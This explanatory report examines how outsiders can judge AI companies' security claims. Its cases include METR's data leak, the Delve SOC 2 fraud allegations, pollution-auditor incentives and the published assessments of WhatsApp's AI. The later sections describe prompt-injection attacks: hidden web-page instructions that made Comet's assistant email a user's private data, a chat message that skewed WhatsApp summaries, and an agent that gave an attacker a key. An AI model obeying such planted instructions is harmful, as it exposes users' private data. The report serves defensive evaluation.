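Around the same time, METR itself accidentally left open a way to query the database behind its public website of test transcripts. By default the queries returned only public data, but a bug made unpublished results accessible too. Those results were supposed to come only from publicly available models, but METR had also put some sensitive material in the database by mistake. That material came from a category that includes the outputs of private models and models' hidden reasoning.

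When the warning arrived, METR turned off nearly all of its public services. It restored this service a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher then found and reported the bug, and METR closed the opening and paid the researcher a reward.

METR believes that no one stole any sensitive data. The hackers sent requests to the same part of the site "in passing", but METR found no indication that they discovered the bug. To steal data, they would also have had to pick out the sensitive transcripts and download them without triggering an error message, which METR considers highly unlikely. This argument is reasonable, but an outsider can't fully check it, because METR increased its logging of database queries after the incidents and doesn't explain how complete the earlier logs were. METR's opening summary also refers to "an unsuccessful attempt to access internal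 data", which sounds more deliberate than the probing METR describes later.

Neither document makes clear whether the public site was in scope. METR's report includes "the web viewer" in the platform, which might mean the site with the transcripts. But according to the same description, outside traffic can reach the live system only through web pages that authorised users open over METR's private network, which doesn't fit a site open to everyone. METR may have meant a separate viewer for staff, or it may have changed the viewer after August 2025. METR also doesn't say when it opened the route to the database. If it did so in spring 2026, the auditor could not have examined that route the previous August.

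The badge would again not have helped outsiders foresee this problem. A reader of a SOC 3-style summary might have learned that the platform stored test results and had a web viewer, but could not have learned who could open the viewer or which data it gave access to.

The full report could have made a reader more confident than either shorter version, because in it METR describes controls that should prevent this sort of leak: a private network around the platform, separation between parts of the network, a review of every software change before it goes live, and a policy restricting confidential data to authorised staff. But the auditor had judged only the design of these controls, and the May problem involved two ordinary operating errors: an opening left by accident and sensitive data stored in the wrong place.

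A reader could have made best use of the full report by asking METR whether the web viewer had a public version, and whether that version shared a database with unpublished results. METR has since moved its public applications into an environment separate from its internal systems, so that a mistake in one shouldn't expose the other. A Type 2 examination covering those months might have caught a lapse in the review of software changes if the site was in scope and the auditor's sample included the relevant change.

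### What a tick leaves out

OpenAI requires a login to view its SOC 2 Type 2 report, but it gives the public a table. Its announcement of the report for the first half of 2025 named the four products covered. The announcement of the 2026 report instead refers readers to OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a page dated 28 July.

The page lists eight products for businesses and schools, with columns for SOC 2 Type 2 and two international standards, ISO/IEC 27701:2019 on privacy and ISO/IEC 27001:2022 on managing information security. Six products have ticks in all three columns. ChatGPT Business and OpenAI Presence, a service for running voice and chat agents, have two ticks each. In a second table, two government products have ticks for all three American public-sector programmes listed.

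In the table's key, a blank means "not in scope or not applicable". A blank is harmless if the standard doesn't apply to the product, but if it does apply and OpenAI left the product out of the examination, the buyer has found a gap and should ask about it. A tick also has two possible meanings, "publicly supported or in scope". The table has no row for the free version of ChatGPT.

A tick also hides any exclusions within a product. METR's platform would have received a tick for a Type 1 report in a table like this one, and readers would not have seen the sentence about developer sandboxes. OpenAI's full report may or may not contain similar exclusions, and the public can't tell from the table. OpenAI could fix the problem with the blanks by using two symbols instead of one. To fix the problem with the ticks, it would have to publish its scope statement, as METR did in only a few sentences.

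### Why SOC 2 reports rarely cover a model's behaviour

METR's platform exists to run AI models that might be dangerous, and METR says in its description that it runs them in "secure, sandboxed environments". Yet none of the controls in the tables covers confining a model, limiting what it may do or preventing it from revealing secrets. In the March incident, the attacker got the key from an agent. METR checks for misbehaving models separately from its SOC 2 report. An initial scan of its tests had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

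The omission follows largely from the AICPA's criteria, which define security as protection against unauthorised access, unauthorised disclosure and damage to systems. When a chatbot obeys an instruction that a stranger has hidden in a document, there may be no unauthorised access in the usual sense. The customer uploaded the document, and the chatbot had permission both to read it and to look up the account details it then gave away. The definition also mentions the misuse of software and improper disclosure of information, so an auditor could reasonably look at this kind of attack. But the AICPA had logins, networks and malicious programs in mind when it wrote the criteria that METR's auditor used.

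Processing integrity comes closer to covering a model's behaviour. It concerns whether a system does what it is meant to do, free from error and from "unauthorized or inadvertent manipulation". That could describe a chatbot that gives correct answers and ignores hidden instructions, but neither METR's report nor OpenAI's covers processing integrity.

Even a report that included it might not help the bank much, because the auditor measures a company against its own commitments to customers. The AICPA says these usually appear in contracts, service agreements and public statements. Suppose a supplier promises that its chatbot will process every request promptly and keep a complete record, but not that its answers will be true. The auditor could find that the supplier met all its commitments even if the chatbot gave pensioners bad advice. A buyer should therefore read the list of commitments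 before the opinion, because the supplier can't fail a test on something it never promised.

The AICPA is revising the criteria. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, reports that the draft adds "points of focus" on manipulating models through prompts, poisoning their training data and monitoring how they behave. Points of focus are suggestions about what to consider under each criterion. Under the present rules, neither the company nor the auditor has to assess every one, and management may adapt those that don't suit its circumstances. The previous revision, in 2022, changed only the points of focus, according to Colby (2023), in *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*. The new draft would also change the criteria themselves. Unless it also changes the rule about points of focus, a company could still get a clean report on an AI product without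 anyone having tried to manipulate the model.

The timetable is slow for a fast-moving technology. The AICPA is taking comments until 15 January 2027, and the new criteria would be required only for examinations starting on or after 31 December 2027, though companies could adopt them earlier. The AICPA has also proposed new rules for the system description, as CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026) reports. Those rules could matter just as much to outsiders, because METR used its description to disclose what it had left out.

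The AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company have created a separate certification for AI, which Bramwell (2026) describes in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*. The partners present it as the first comprehensive independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. They are describing their own product, but the claim suggests that the AICPA does not regard a SOC 2 report as such a review.

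## Assessors chosen and paid by the company they assess

METR's SOC 2 report gave readers no reason to doubt that the auditor had done the work, but other reports may not deserve the same trust. In March 2026 an anonymous customer accused Delve, a start-up that sells software for getting through SOC 2 and similar examinations, of fabricating evidence and supplying auditors who signed whatever it gave them. Delve denies this. Delve's customers had chosen and paid for their own examinations, as AI developers usually do, and most people who relied on the results never saw a full report.

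Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded Delve after dropping out of MIT in 2023, and the start-up accelerator Y Combinator accepted it. According to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), its valuation soon reached $300 million. Delve helped customers assemble their evidence and could also introduce them to an auditor.

### What the anonymous customer alleged

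In December 2025 Delve's customers received an email saying that a spreadsheet with links to their draft reports had been open to the public. One customer then pooled notes with others and published an analysis under a pseudonym. That analysis, *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), counted 494 SOC 2 reports among the leaked files, 259 of them Type 2.

DeepDelver found the same clumsy sentence about scanning devices in 493 of the 494 reports. Some accounts overstate this finding. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, for example, describes 493 reports as near-identical, but the count covers any report containing that sentence. Companies that start from the same template will share sentences even if they have done nothing wrong.

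The test results are harder to explain innocently. In all 259 Type 2 reports, the same four controls "could not be tested" because nothing had happened to trigger them. According to the reports, no company had a security incident, a significant change in key staff or a departing customer. The fourth control, cyber insurance, also went untested because there had been no incidents, which has no bearing on whether a company is insured. If 99% of companies lose no customers in a three-month period, which seems generous, the chance that all 259 would lose none is about 7%. At 95%, the chance is about two in a million.

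DeepDelver also found drafts that contained the auditor's tests, results and favourable conclusion before the customer had filled in the description of its own company. One draft had one audit firm's name on the cover and another firm's licence number inside.

The allegations about evidence rest more on personal experience. Delve's software offered ready-made board minutes, risk assessments and security drills, and DeepDelver's employer accepted minutes of a board meeting that never took place. DeepDelver says Delve also marked training and background checks as complete for employees who had done neither. Delve had advertised American auditors, but DeepDelver traced the two firms that handled nearly all recent customers to India, with mailboxes or virtual offices in the United States. This makes it hard for a reader to find out who did the examination and whether that person had a licence,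 though an Indian auditor can do good work.

DeepDelver is anonymous and plainly angry, but also admits that their own employer kept quiet when Delve's software gave false answers to a customer's security questionnaire. The leaked files are public, so other people can repeat the counts. The counts can't establish whether an auditor tested anything after Delve produced a draft. DeepDelver compared some final reports with their drafts and found that only a digital signature had changed.

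### Delve's reply and what happened next

Delve says in its *Response to Misleading Claims* that it issues no audit reports. It says that licensed auditors test the controls and write the final opinion, and that customers may bring their own auditor. Delve attributes the similar wording to standard sets of controls, and describes the board minutes as templates for customers to edit. This is a fair answer to the complaint about shared sentences, but it does not explain why drafts contained test results. Delve also says that the auditors supplied its templates. If those templates included the results, the auditors drafted their findings before seeing any evidence.

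A second reply, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, was more apologetic. In it, Kaushik conceded that Delve had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standard. He offered customers free re-audits and penetration tests, stopped all automation related to audits, and promised to remove audit firms that did not meet Delve's standards. That last promise seems inconsistent with the first reply, which had called the auditors established and accredited.

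Kaushik also alleged that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences, copied its data and used it in a smear campaign. In a December email that DeepDelver reproduces, he had blamed the exposed spreadsheet on human error. Both explanations could be true, but neither shows whether the reports were accurate.

Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory. Hills, in *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims*, reports that Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, said it had asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down. Kocalar called it "parting ways", The Tech reported. WeMoral mentions a class action, but its claims are also allegations until a court rules on them. Fortune's *Greenboard raises $15.5 million Series A to keep compliance from slowing down* (May 2026) still referred to allegations.

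Lema AI's *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms* describes a notice in which the AICPA promised to act against members if the auditors in such a case turned out to be unlicensed, to have broken professional standards or to have avoided peer review. Peer review is the system in which accountants inspect one another's work.

Several of Delve's customers were AI companies. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that the dictation company Wispr Flow, the sales-agent company 11x and Lovable, whose product writes software from plain-language requests, all announced moves to rival platforms. Another customer, Scape, insisted that its security controls were real and did not depend on Delve. Scape's *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) says the open question is whether anyone had properly verified them. That distinction is reasonable, because a worthless report does not change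 how secure a company is and gives its customers no reason to revise their original estimate. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that the companies that relied on the certifications may still be legally liable.

LiteLLM, whose open-source software gives developers one way to reach AI models from many suppliers, had obtained two security certifications through Delve. On 24 March 2026, days after the allegations came out, attackers published two compromised versions of the software that stole passwords and keys and installed a back door. The public library that distributes the software blocked them after about 40 minutes, according to *Best LiteLLM Alternatives in 2026* (2026), a page by WSO2, a competitor. Digital Today, citing TechCrunch, reported that LiteLLM then said it would seek certification again through Delve's rival Vanta and choose its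 own independent auditor.

Companies with sound certifications also get hacked, so the attack does not prove that the certifications were empty. A thorough auditor might have examined who could publish new versions of the software, or might have left that outside the scope. The case shows that a company with access to other people's AI keys had relied on Delve, and that a customer could not have told from the company's badges how much work had gone into them.

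### Which signs were visible to whom

If the final reports matched the leaked drafts, a careful reader of even one of them could have found something wrong.

| Sign | Reader of a badge or public trust page | Reader of one full report | Reader of several companies' reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test result that does not fit the control, as with insurance | No | Yes | Yes |
| A claim to cover all five SOC 2 subjects, with tests only for security | No | Yes | Yes |
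| The wrong audit firm's licence number | No | Yes, by looking up the number | Yes |
| Identical tests and results for different companies | No | No | Yes |
| Conclusions written before the company described itself | No | No | No, only in unfinished drafts |
| Identical lists of security measures on public trust pages | Yes, by comparing pages | No | No |

The surprising last row concerns the "trust pages" that Delve hosted, on which customers advertised their security measures. DeepDelver compared 322 pages that covered only SOC 2 and found the same 51 measures on 321 of them. A new customer could publish a page full of green ticks before doing any work. Anyone could have made this comparison, but a person checking one supplier has no obvious reason to look at the pages of 300 others.

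The identical test results were stronger evidence, but confidentiality terms made them hard to find. Someone who isn't allowed to share a supplier's report can't easily discover that someone else has the same one with a different logo. A bank collects reports from dozens of suppliers and an insurer from hundreds of clients, so either could compare the auditors' tests without breaking confidentiality.

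Outsiders would need to compare the sections on the auditor's tests and results. Stock wording there suggests that the auditor may not have tested much, while stock wording in the company's description of itself suggests a lazy client. Lovable's report, which came from a different auditor, had Delve's stock text in the company's description, but DeepDelver thought the tests were specific to Lovable.

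According to DeepDelver, quite a few large companies ticked a box without ever opening the report. Others asked to see the penetration test and the latest risk assessment. DeepDelver's employer had no honest version of either, and it lost several deals as a result. Joseph Lazzarotti, a lawyer at Jackson Lewis, argues in *The Delve Scandal* that companies that receive a SOC 2 report can't treat it as a box-ticking exercise.

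Accountants had been complaining about template reports before anyone accused Delve. *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (Journal of Accountancy, February 2026) describes dozens of software vendors that promise a SOC 2 report within weeks or even hours. Many refer customers to networks of small accounting firms, some with overseas operations. Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman said that any five reports from such a firm are the same apart from the client's logo. O'Brien and the other critics quoted work for firms that lose business to cheaper rivals, and the vendors reply that their tools make SOC 2 more accessible. But the critics' worry about independence applies whatever a firm charges, because an accounting firm that gets most of its clients from one vendor has a strong reason not to fail them, especially if the vendor has already promised a good result.

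In May the AICPA told peer reviewers how to respond. *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (Journal of Accountancy, 2026) explains that identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests across clients are a sign that a firm has not followed professional standards. Reviewers who suspect a problem should compare several reports, often about five. One file is often not enough, so a reviewer who checked only one could not detect much more than the bank could. Lema AI points out that new firms can also sell reports for some time before their first peer review.

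### A randomised trial of who pays the auditor

We can't tell from the Delve affair how much the method of payment matters, because a careless or dishonest assessor might fail under any arrangement. The best causal evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain plants must have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to change the system for some of these plants, chosen at random (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

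The trial ran for two years and covered 473 plants. The 240 plants in the control group kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Technicians then returned to some of the plants to repeat the measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. They wrongly passed 29% of readings, judging by the technicians' repeat measurements. The reform cut false passes by about 80%, which implies a rate of roughly 6%.

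For particulates (soot and dust), ordinary auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit, but 59% actually did. Even if every plant they failed had broken the limit, they passed 52 of the 59 violators in every 100 plants. A neighbour who saw a favourable audit should therefore have lowered the estimated chance of a violation only from 59% to about 56%. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, the same as for the lenient assessor in the bank example.

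Plants in the reformed group then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts coming from the worst polluters. Audits can therefore change a company's behavior as well as inform outsiders. Once a bad reading was likely to reach the regulator, the plants had a reason to fix the problem.

Some auditors worked in both groups at the same time and reported more truthfully at the plants that had not hired them, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The trial does not isolate the effect of payment, because it tested random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements and bonuses for accuracy together. A developer that adopted only one of these should not expect the full effect.

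### When the weakest companies want the badge most

Payment by the client also affects which companies seek an assessment. Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results*, looked up websites that had bought a privacy seal from TRUSTe in the safety ratings of SiteAdvisor, which checked sites for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the certified sites untrustworthy, against 2.5% of the others.

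The odds that a site was untrustworthy were about 2.2 times as high with the seal as without it, so a visitor who saw the seal should have trusted the site slightly less. Edelman attributes this to adverse selection. If a certifier checks little, a site with something to hide gains much more from the seal than an honest site does, so it is more willing to pay. He did not find the same pattern for a stricter seal from the Better Business Bureau, an American business-standards group, and this supports his explanation.

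The study is observational, and its two measures do not match perfectly, because a site could keep its privacy promises and still offer harmful downloads. But the charge of lax checking gained some support in 2014, when the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped its promised annual review more than 1,000 times. TRUSTe settled the case.

The conditions for adverse selection exist in the SOC 2 market. DeepDelver's employer negotiated Delve's price down from $15,000 to $6,000, including another certification and a penetration test. By its own estimate, accepting the defaults took about four hours plus two for each employee, while doing the job properly later took more than 200. A company with ten employees would save at least 176 hours, and one with weak controls would also avoid fixing them. Unlike the TRUSTe seal, however, SOC 2 reports are demanded by so many large customers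 that careful companies need them too. This should keep the average holder from being worse than the average company without one.

### How far the Gujarat result applies to AI

AI assessments share the features of the old system in Gujarat that seem to have caused its problems. The developer picks the assessor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire it again the next year. OpenAI's rule that no payment depends on the results removes the most direct incentive to report favorable ones, but an assessor who wants the next contract may still hesitate to report a harsh finding. AI developers also have leverage that the factories lacked, because they decide how much access an outsider gets to an unreleased model.

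The reform would be harder to copy for AI security. In Gujarat, the law set a limit for each pollutant, and a technician could check a reading by measuring the same chimney again. No equivalent instrument exists for measuring a chatbot's security. If one skilled tester finds a way to extract customers' account details and another does not, the second may have been unlucky rather than dishonest. Fining testers for every miss would punish bad luck, and might encourage them to report trivial problems to protect themselves.

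A supervisor could partly solve this problem by planting known flaws in copies of the chatbot and giving them to assessors who don't know which flaws are there. The share of flawed copies that passed would estimate how often weak systems get a clean report. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so the estimate would probably be too low, but the test would still catch an assessor who had barely looked.

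Random assignment also requires a pool of qualified assessors. Many accountants can examine access controls, but few organisations can test whether a frontier model will help with a cyberattack or hide its intentions, and some of those have worked for the developer or compete with it. If only three qualify and one has a conflict of interest, random assignment does little more than choose between the other two. The factories also had to submit to an audit, whereas most AI assessments are voluntary, so a developer that disliked its assigned assessor could cancel.

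The Gujarat approach therefore fits SOC 2 examinations better than tests of model behaviour. An independent checker can test a claim that backups run daily by checking whether the log behind it exists.

### Does reputation keep assessors honest?

Defenders of payment by the client argue that an assessor's reputation is its most valuable asset. In their view, a firm with 500 clients would be foolish to risk them all to please one, and a firm that expects to stay in business for years has more to lose from a scandal than from a cancelled contract. If buyers learn that a firm is lenient, its reports lose their value and clients stop paying for them.

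Parts of the Delve affair support this. Prominent customers announced soon after the allegations that they were leaving, and LiteLLM decided to choose its own auditor. Some of DeepDelver's prospective customers had been sceptical enough to withhold contracts even before the leak, and such scrutiny gives an assessor good reason to be careful.

But a failure can only hurt an assessor's reputation if people discover it. The rush away from Delve began only after confidential drafts leaked. Ordinarily, a lenient assessor's clients know it is lenient and have no reason to complain, while the outsiders who would object see only one report each. Leniency then brings repeat business. The auditors in Gujarat had reputations and hoped to be hired again, and they still passed plants that broke the law.

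Professional discipline is meant to fill this gap. Probo, a competitor of Delve, claims in *An open letter to AICPA and ISO accreditation bodies* (2026) that audit firms had kept their licences even though people had repeatedly reported them for meaningless SOC 2 work. Probo has an obvious interest in saying so, and the AICPA's later guidance to peer reviewers suggests that the complaints had some effect. Even a severe penalty can come too late. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, collapsed in 2002 after its client Enron turned out to be a fraud. Fear of such a collapse had not made it stand up to Enron, which paid it $52 million in 2000.

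### Other ways to pay for an assessment

Brundage and colleagues propose audits that AI developers would usually pay for themselves, but they also consider alternatives. The closest to the Gujarat reform is a common fund. Developers would pay a levy, perhaps in proportion to their revenue or computing power, and an independent body would choose the assessor and set the fee. An assessor could then report harsh findings without losing a client. But developers that control the fund could appoint a body that favours lenient assessors. Membership would also have to be compulsory, or the developers with most to hide would stay out.

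The people who rely on an assessment could pay for it instead. Investors used to buy ratings from credit rating agencies, which gave the agencies a reason to please investors. From about 1970 the agencies began charging the companies they rated, partly because photocopiers had made it easy to share a rating without paying. A bank that commissioned its own test of a chatbot would face the same problem, because every other bank would prefer to wait for the result rather than pay. Insurers have a better reason to pay, because they lose money when a weak system passes. For this reason, fire insurers helped fund the early work of Underwriters Laboratories, the product-testing organisation. However, an insurer cares mainly about the losses its policies cover, which may exclude the most catastrophic ones, and it has little reason to share what it learns with competitors.

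Governments can pay for assessments of harms that no insurer covers. They can also compel access, which a private assessor can't. But they may struggle to match AI companies' salaries, and may go easy on a developer they regard as a national champion or a supplier to their armed forces. Charitable funding avoids the conflicts of interest that come with client fees and government money. But even METR, which takes no fees, depends on developers for access, so a developer that disliked its conclusions could make its work much harder.

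Where none of these is practical, a developer can keep paying the assessor but give up some of its power over it. It could sign a contract for several years that fixes the fee and the level of access at the start, and that it can't cancel because of an unwelcome finding. It could also promise to announce when it dismisses an assessor or one resigns. American law requires listed companies to report a change of financial auditor within four business days and to disclose certain recent disagreements with the old one. A similar notice from an AI developer would give the bank a reason to ask the departing assessor what had happened, although a non-disclosure agreement might prevent the assessor from answering.

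## Penetration-test letters and published test reports

Outsiders usually see even less of what penetration testers found than of what auditors found. Salesforce is as brief about tests of its own services as it is about OpenAI's. Its "Full Scope" summary covers the last three tests but lists no findings. It again refers readers to the SOC 2 report and adds only that Salesforce resolves flaws according to "corporate policy and industry best practice". The summary for a service called Qualified, dated August 2026, has the same wording. An older one, for Diffeo, doesn't mention the SOC 2 report.

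### How a letter and an audit can rely on each other

A customer who follows that reference may not learn much more. The testing firm Strike notes in *Penetration testing evidence for your SOC 2 report* that the SOC 2 criteria don't require a penetration test and mention one only as an example of how management can evaluate its controls. Strike says almost every audit includes one anyway. A company can list an annual test as one of its controls, and the auditor then checks that the test took place.

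The SOC 2 Type 2 report published by ContractPodAI (2025), an AI software company, shows how an auditor tested controls that the company itself had specified. To check that the company screened new staff, the auditor looked at completed background-check forms for a sample of new employees. To check an anonymous hotline, the auditor watched an employee call the number. The usual result is "No exceptions noted." An auditor who checked an annual penetration test in this way might need to see only the attestation letter. Secure Ideas' *What is an Attestation Letter?* says audits often require such letters, and Blaze, another testing firm, advertises one that it says the customer's auditor will accept.

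A customer may learn no more about what the testers found from the SOC 2 report than from the penetration-test letter, because the auditor may have relied on that letter as evidence.

An audit can provide independent evidence of repairs if the auditor takes a sample of serious findings and checks when the company fixed each one. METR lists a control of this kind for flaws found by automated scans, but its Type 1 auditor did not test whether the control worked. Customers who can read Salesforce's SOC 2 report can check whether the auditor inspected any fixes.

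### Reading a letter line by line

The table takes the usual contents of an attestation letter, as Packetlabs lists them, and shows how much each line establishes.

| Line | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Client | The letter is about another company | Whether the testers examined the product the reader is buying |
| Tester | The company only tested itself | Who did the work and how skilled they were |
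| Dates | The test is years old | How many hours it took and what has changed since |
| Scope | The testers ignored the systems named | Which systems and kinds of attack the client excluded |
| Method | The testers followed no recognised standard | Whether they had logins or source code, and how much they got through |
| Summary of findings | Whatever the wording denies, such as a "critical" finding | How many lesser findings there were, and what counts as critical |
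| Fixes | The company did nothing about the findings mentioned | Whether "addressed" means fixed, and who checked |

A letter can include much more than this. Intigriti's *Hybrid Penetration Test Results* (2022) is a sample letter for an invented client, from a platform that matches companies with freelance testers. The test ran from 15 to 31 January, but one researcher did all the work in 40 hours, testing four web addresses and an Android app without access to source code. The letter lists 12 findings, five of them rated high or worse. According to the letter, an attacker could have taken over an administrator's account and reached personal data, details that few suppliers would be eager to send to a customer.

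Its appendix may be the most useful part. It lists dozens of kinds of flaw that the test did not count, and it excludes password guessing and tricking staff from the test. The hackers who targeted METR in May 2026 sent deceptive messages to its staff, so a test on these terms would not have covered one of their main methods. Intigriti marks a flaw as a duplicate if the client already knew about it from its own tests, and the summary counts only unique findings. A company that had known about a serious flaw for a year without fixing it could therefore get a letter that doesn't mention it.

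The invented client also asked whether it had fixed some earlier flaws on its website, and whether anyone could get past the Android app's login. The letter doesn't directly answer either question. Its only statement about repairs is that the client will make them. One of Packetlabs' sample phrases, "Medium-risk findings under review", is an even weaker commitment, since the company may review a finding and decide not to fix it.

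Testing firms also differ on when they issue a letter. Qualysec's *Letter Of Attestation* says the firm issues one only after confirming that the client has fixed every vulnerability. Cobalt describes its letters as proof that a company commissioned a test. Oneleet's *Penetration test documents* says its letter gives the number of vulnerabilities found. If Qualysec keeps to its rule, its letter is evidence that the client fixed what the testers found. If a firm gives every client a letter, having one is no evidence of fixes, because clients who fixed nothing have one too. The two kinds of letter could look identical, so a reader would have to ask the firm whether it ever refuses to issue one.

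### Two published tests of WhatsApp's AI

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that Meta, its owner, can't read them, but an AI model can't summarise messages without reading them. Meta (2025) therefore built Private Processing, which runs the model in a sealed-off part of a server that is meant to keep out even Meta's engineers. Meta hired two security firms to test it, and both full reports are public.

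Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by six consultants from 3 to 28 February 2025, with full access to the source code. The consultants returned in April and May to check Meta's fixes, which took five working days' effort. NCC Group's *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) covers the service that summarises messages.

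| | Trail of Bits | NCC Group |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 12 engineer-weeks | 115 person-days |
| High | 8: 6 fixed, 2 partly fixed | None |
| Medium | 4: all fixed | 3: all fixed |
| Low | 4: 1 fixed, 3 not fixed | 14: 10 fixed, 1 not fixed, 3 "risk accepted" |
| Informational | 12: 5 fixed, 2 partly fixed, 5 not fixed | 4: 3 fixed, 1 "risk accepted" |
| Total | 28: 16 fixed, 4 partly fixed, 8 not fixed | 21: 16 fixed, 1 not fixed, 4 "risk accepted" |

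A test's dates reveal little about how much work went into it. The test in Intigriti's sample letter lasted about two thirds as long as Trail of Bits' test but took only about a twelfth of the working hours.

From the same test, Trail of Bits could have written this letter, which is invented:

Trail of Bits independently assessed the security of WhatsApp Private Processing between 3 and 28 February 2025. It found no critical issues, and Meta has fixed or mitigated all high- and medium-severity issues.

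Every word of the summary is defensible, but the severity scale in the Trail of Bits report stops at "high", so the testers could not have rated any finding critical. "Mitigated" includes two serious findings that Meta only partly fixed. The summary also omits the total of eight serious findings.

One of those two matters a good deal to outsiders. In April 2025 Meta promised that independent researchers would be able to verify the system continuously. But Hess and colleagues found that outsiders could not rebuild the published software from public source code, so they could not fully confirm its security by reading that code. Meta has made progress on this and says it is working on the rest. The other concerns whether the app can distinguish Meta's own machines from someone else's machines with the same kind of chip.

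The letter would also leave out the limits of the test. Meta wants the system to withstand insiders with physical access to the servers, but the testers did not try tampering with the hardware. They also did not review the outside companies that hide users' identities and publish records of the software. The letter would not include Meta's reasons for leaving flaws open, either. For example, Meta kept a version of a common encryption library with a known minor flaw because the latest version slowed the service down and Meta saw no practical way to exploit the flaw.

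Public summaries of this test leave out some of these details, although the full report is public. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), a web page about the report, gives the title and severity of all 28 findings but not which ones Meta fixed. A later blog post, Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), opens by mentioning several vulnerabilities, "all of which Meta has patched", and only much further down says that eight of the 28 findings remain unresolved. The opening may refer only to the flaws that the post goes on to describe, but CyberInsider (2026) then reported that Meta had addressed all the identified issues before release.

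### When two assessors rate the same flaw differently

Both firms noticed that WhatsApp trusted a server's own statement about its security updates without checking it against the chip maker's certificate. Trail of Bits rated this flaw high and NCC rated it low. NCC also gave low ratings to three other problems that Trail of Bits rated high. But when both firms found that approvals for old software never expired, NCC rated the problem medium and Trail of Bits rated it only informational.

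The firms largely agreed on the facts of the first flaw. Trail of Bits rates severity and difficulty separately, and rated both high. NCC combines impact and ease of attack into one score, so it rated the flaw low because the attack was hard to carry out, despite its high impact. Bakos Lang and colleagues describe their ratings in the NCC report as more relative than absolute. Still, someone writing a letter based on that report could truthfully say that the testers found no high-risk flaws, while someone working from the Trail of Bits report would have to account for eight.

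A finding's fix status can also leave out important details. NCC's summary lists three low-risk findings as "Risk Accepted", but their retest result was "Not Fixed". When Meta set a 90-day limit on the approvals that had never expired, NCC marked the flaw as fixed, although it had noted that limits of about a week are common for similar certificates. A customer who read only "fixed" would not know that old software could have stayed acceptable for three months. Trail of Bits later recorded a three-week limit for the main software images, so Meta may have tightened the limit in between.

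The reports even differ on a basic feature of the design. Hess and colleagues confirm that approved software must appear in a public ledger that nobody can rewrite. Bakos Lang and colleagues write that Meta did not appear to use such a log, and that an outside company signed the files and published them instead. The system may have changed between the reviews, or the two teams may have used words differently. The discrepancy is worth asking Meta about, and two short letters would not have revealed it.

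A reader with both lists can also roughly estimate how many vulnerabilities both firms missed. heise online's *Writing Help* adds the lists together to get 49 vulnerabilities, but about seven appear on both, so there are about 42 different ones. Those seven are about a third of NCC's 21 findings. If Trail of Bits found the same share of all the vulnerabilities, its 28 findings would be a third of about 84, and both firms would have missed about 42.

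This estimate is very uncertain. The teams had different specialities and put some minor points in appendices, which would make it too high, but it is too low if some flaws are hard for anyone to find. Most of the missing findings would presumably be minor, like most of those listed. Even so, the estimate is a reason not to assume that two long reviews by good firms found nearly everything.

### Why tests of AI products are harder to summarise

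Only one of the 49 findings, from NCC, is about manipulating the model through what people write to it. Someone who joined a group chat late could post a message that affected another member's summary and might leak earlier messages through a link. Meta made links in summaries unclickable, and NCC marked the finding as fixed. In ordinary software, that usually means the flaw is gone, but here the model can still be misled. Bakos Lang and colleagues explain that this weakness, known as prompt injection, is common to all large language models and has no direct cure, so developers have to limit the damage it can do.

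Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes a test that Perplexity, an AI company, commissioned in April 2025, before it launched its Comet web browser. Comet has an AI assistant that can act for the user and open websites where the user is already logged in. The testers found four techniques for hiding instructions in a web page and used them to get the assistant to send them a user's private email when the user asked for a summary of the page.

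The account explains the attacks in detail, but it doesn't give the hours worked, the severity of the findings or a list of fixes. The evidence that Perplexity closed the gaps before launch is a quotation from its own security lead. Comet came out in July, and in August the rival browser company Brave reported security vulnerabilities in it, according to Windows Central's *A perfect trust chain gone rogue*. Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security* describes Brave's discovery as another case of prompt injection. Perplexity may have fixed everything Trail of Bits showed it. If it had given customers a letter saying so in July, the letter could have been accurate and still left them too confident.

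Small differences in wording can also decide whether an attack works. One of the Comet attacks contained accidental spelling mistakes, and it stopped working when the testers corrected them. If they had spelled everything correctly the first time, they might have recorded that attack as a failure. A reported failure is therefore weaker evidence of security for an AI model than for a login page, where the same input normally gives the same result.

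A product can change after it is tested. Meta replaced the software that runs the model between the first test of Private Processing and the fix review, and NCC warns that the code it examined may differ from the code at launch. This happens with all software, but a new model can respond differently to every prompt in the test even if the code around it stays the same. WhatsApp partly addresses this by publishing digital fingerprints of the model and its instructions. These let outsiders see that something has changed, but only people who sign a non-disclosure agreement can see what changed.

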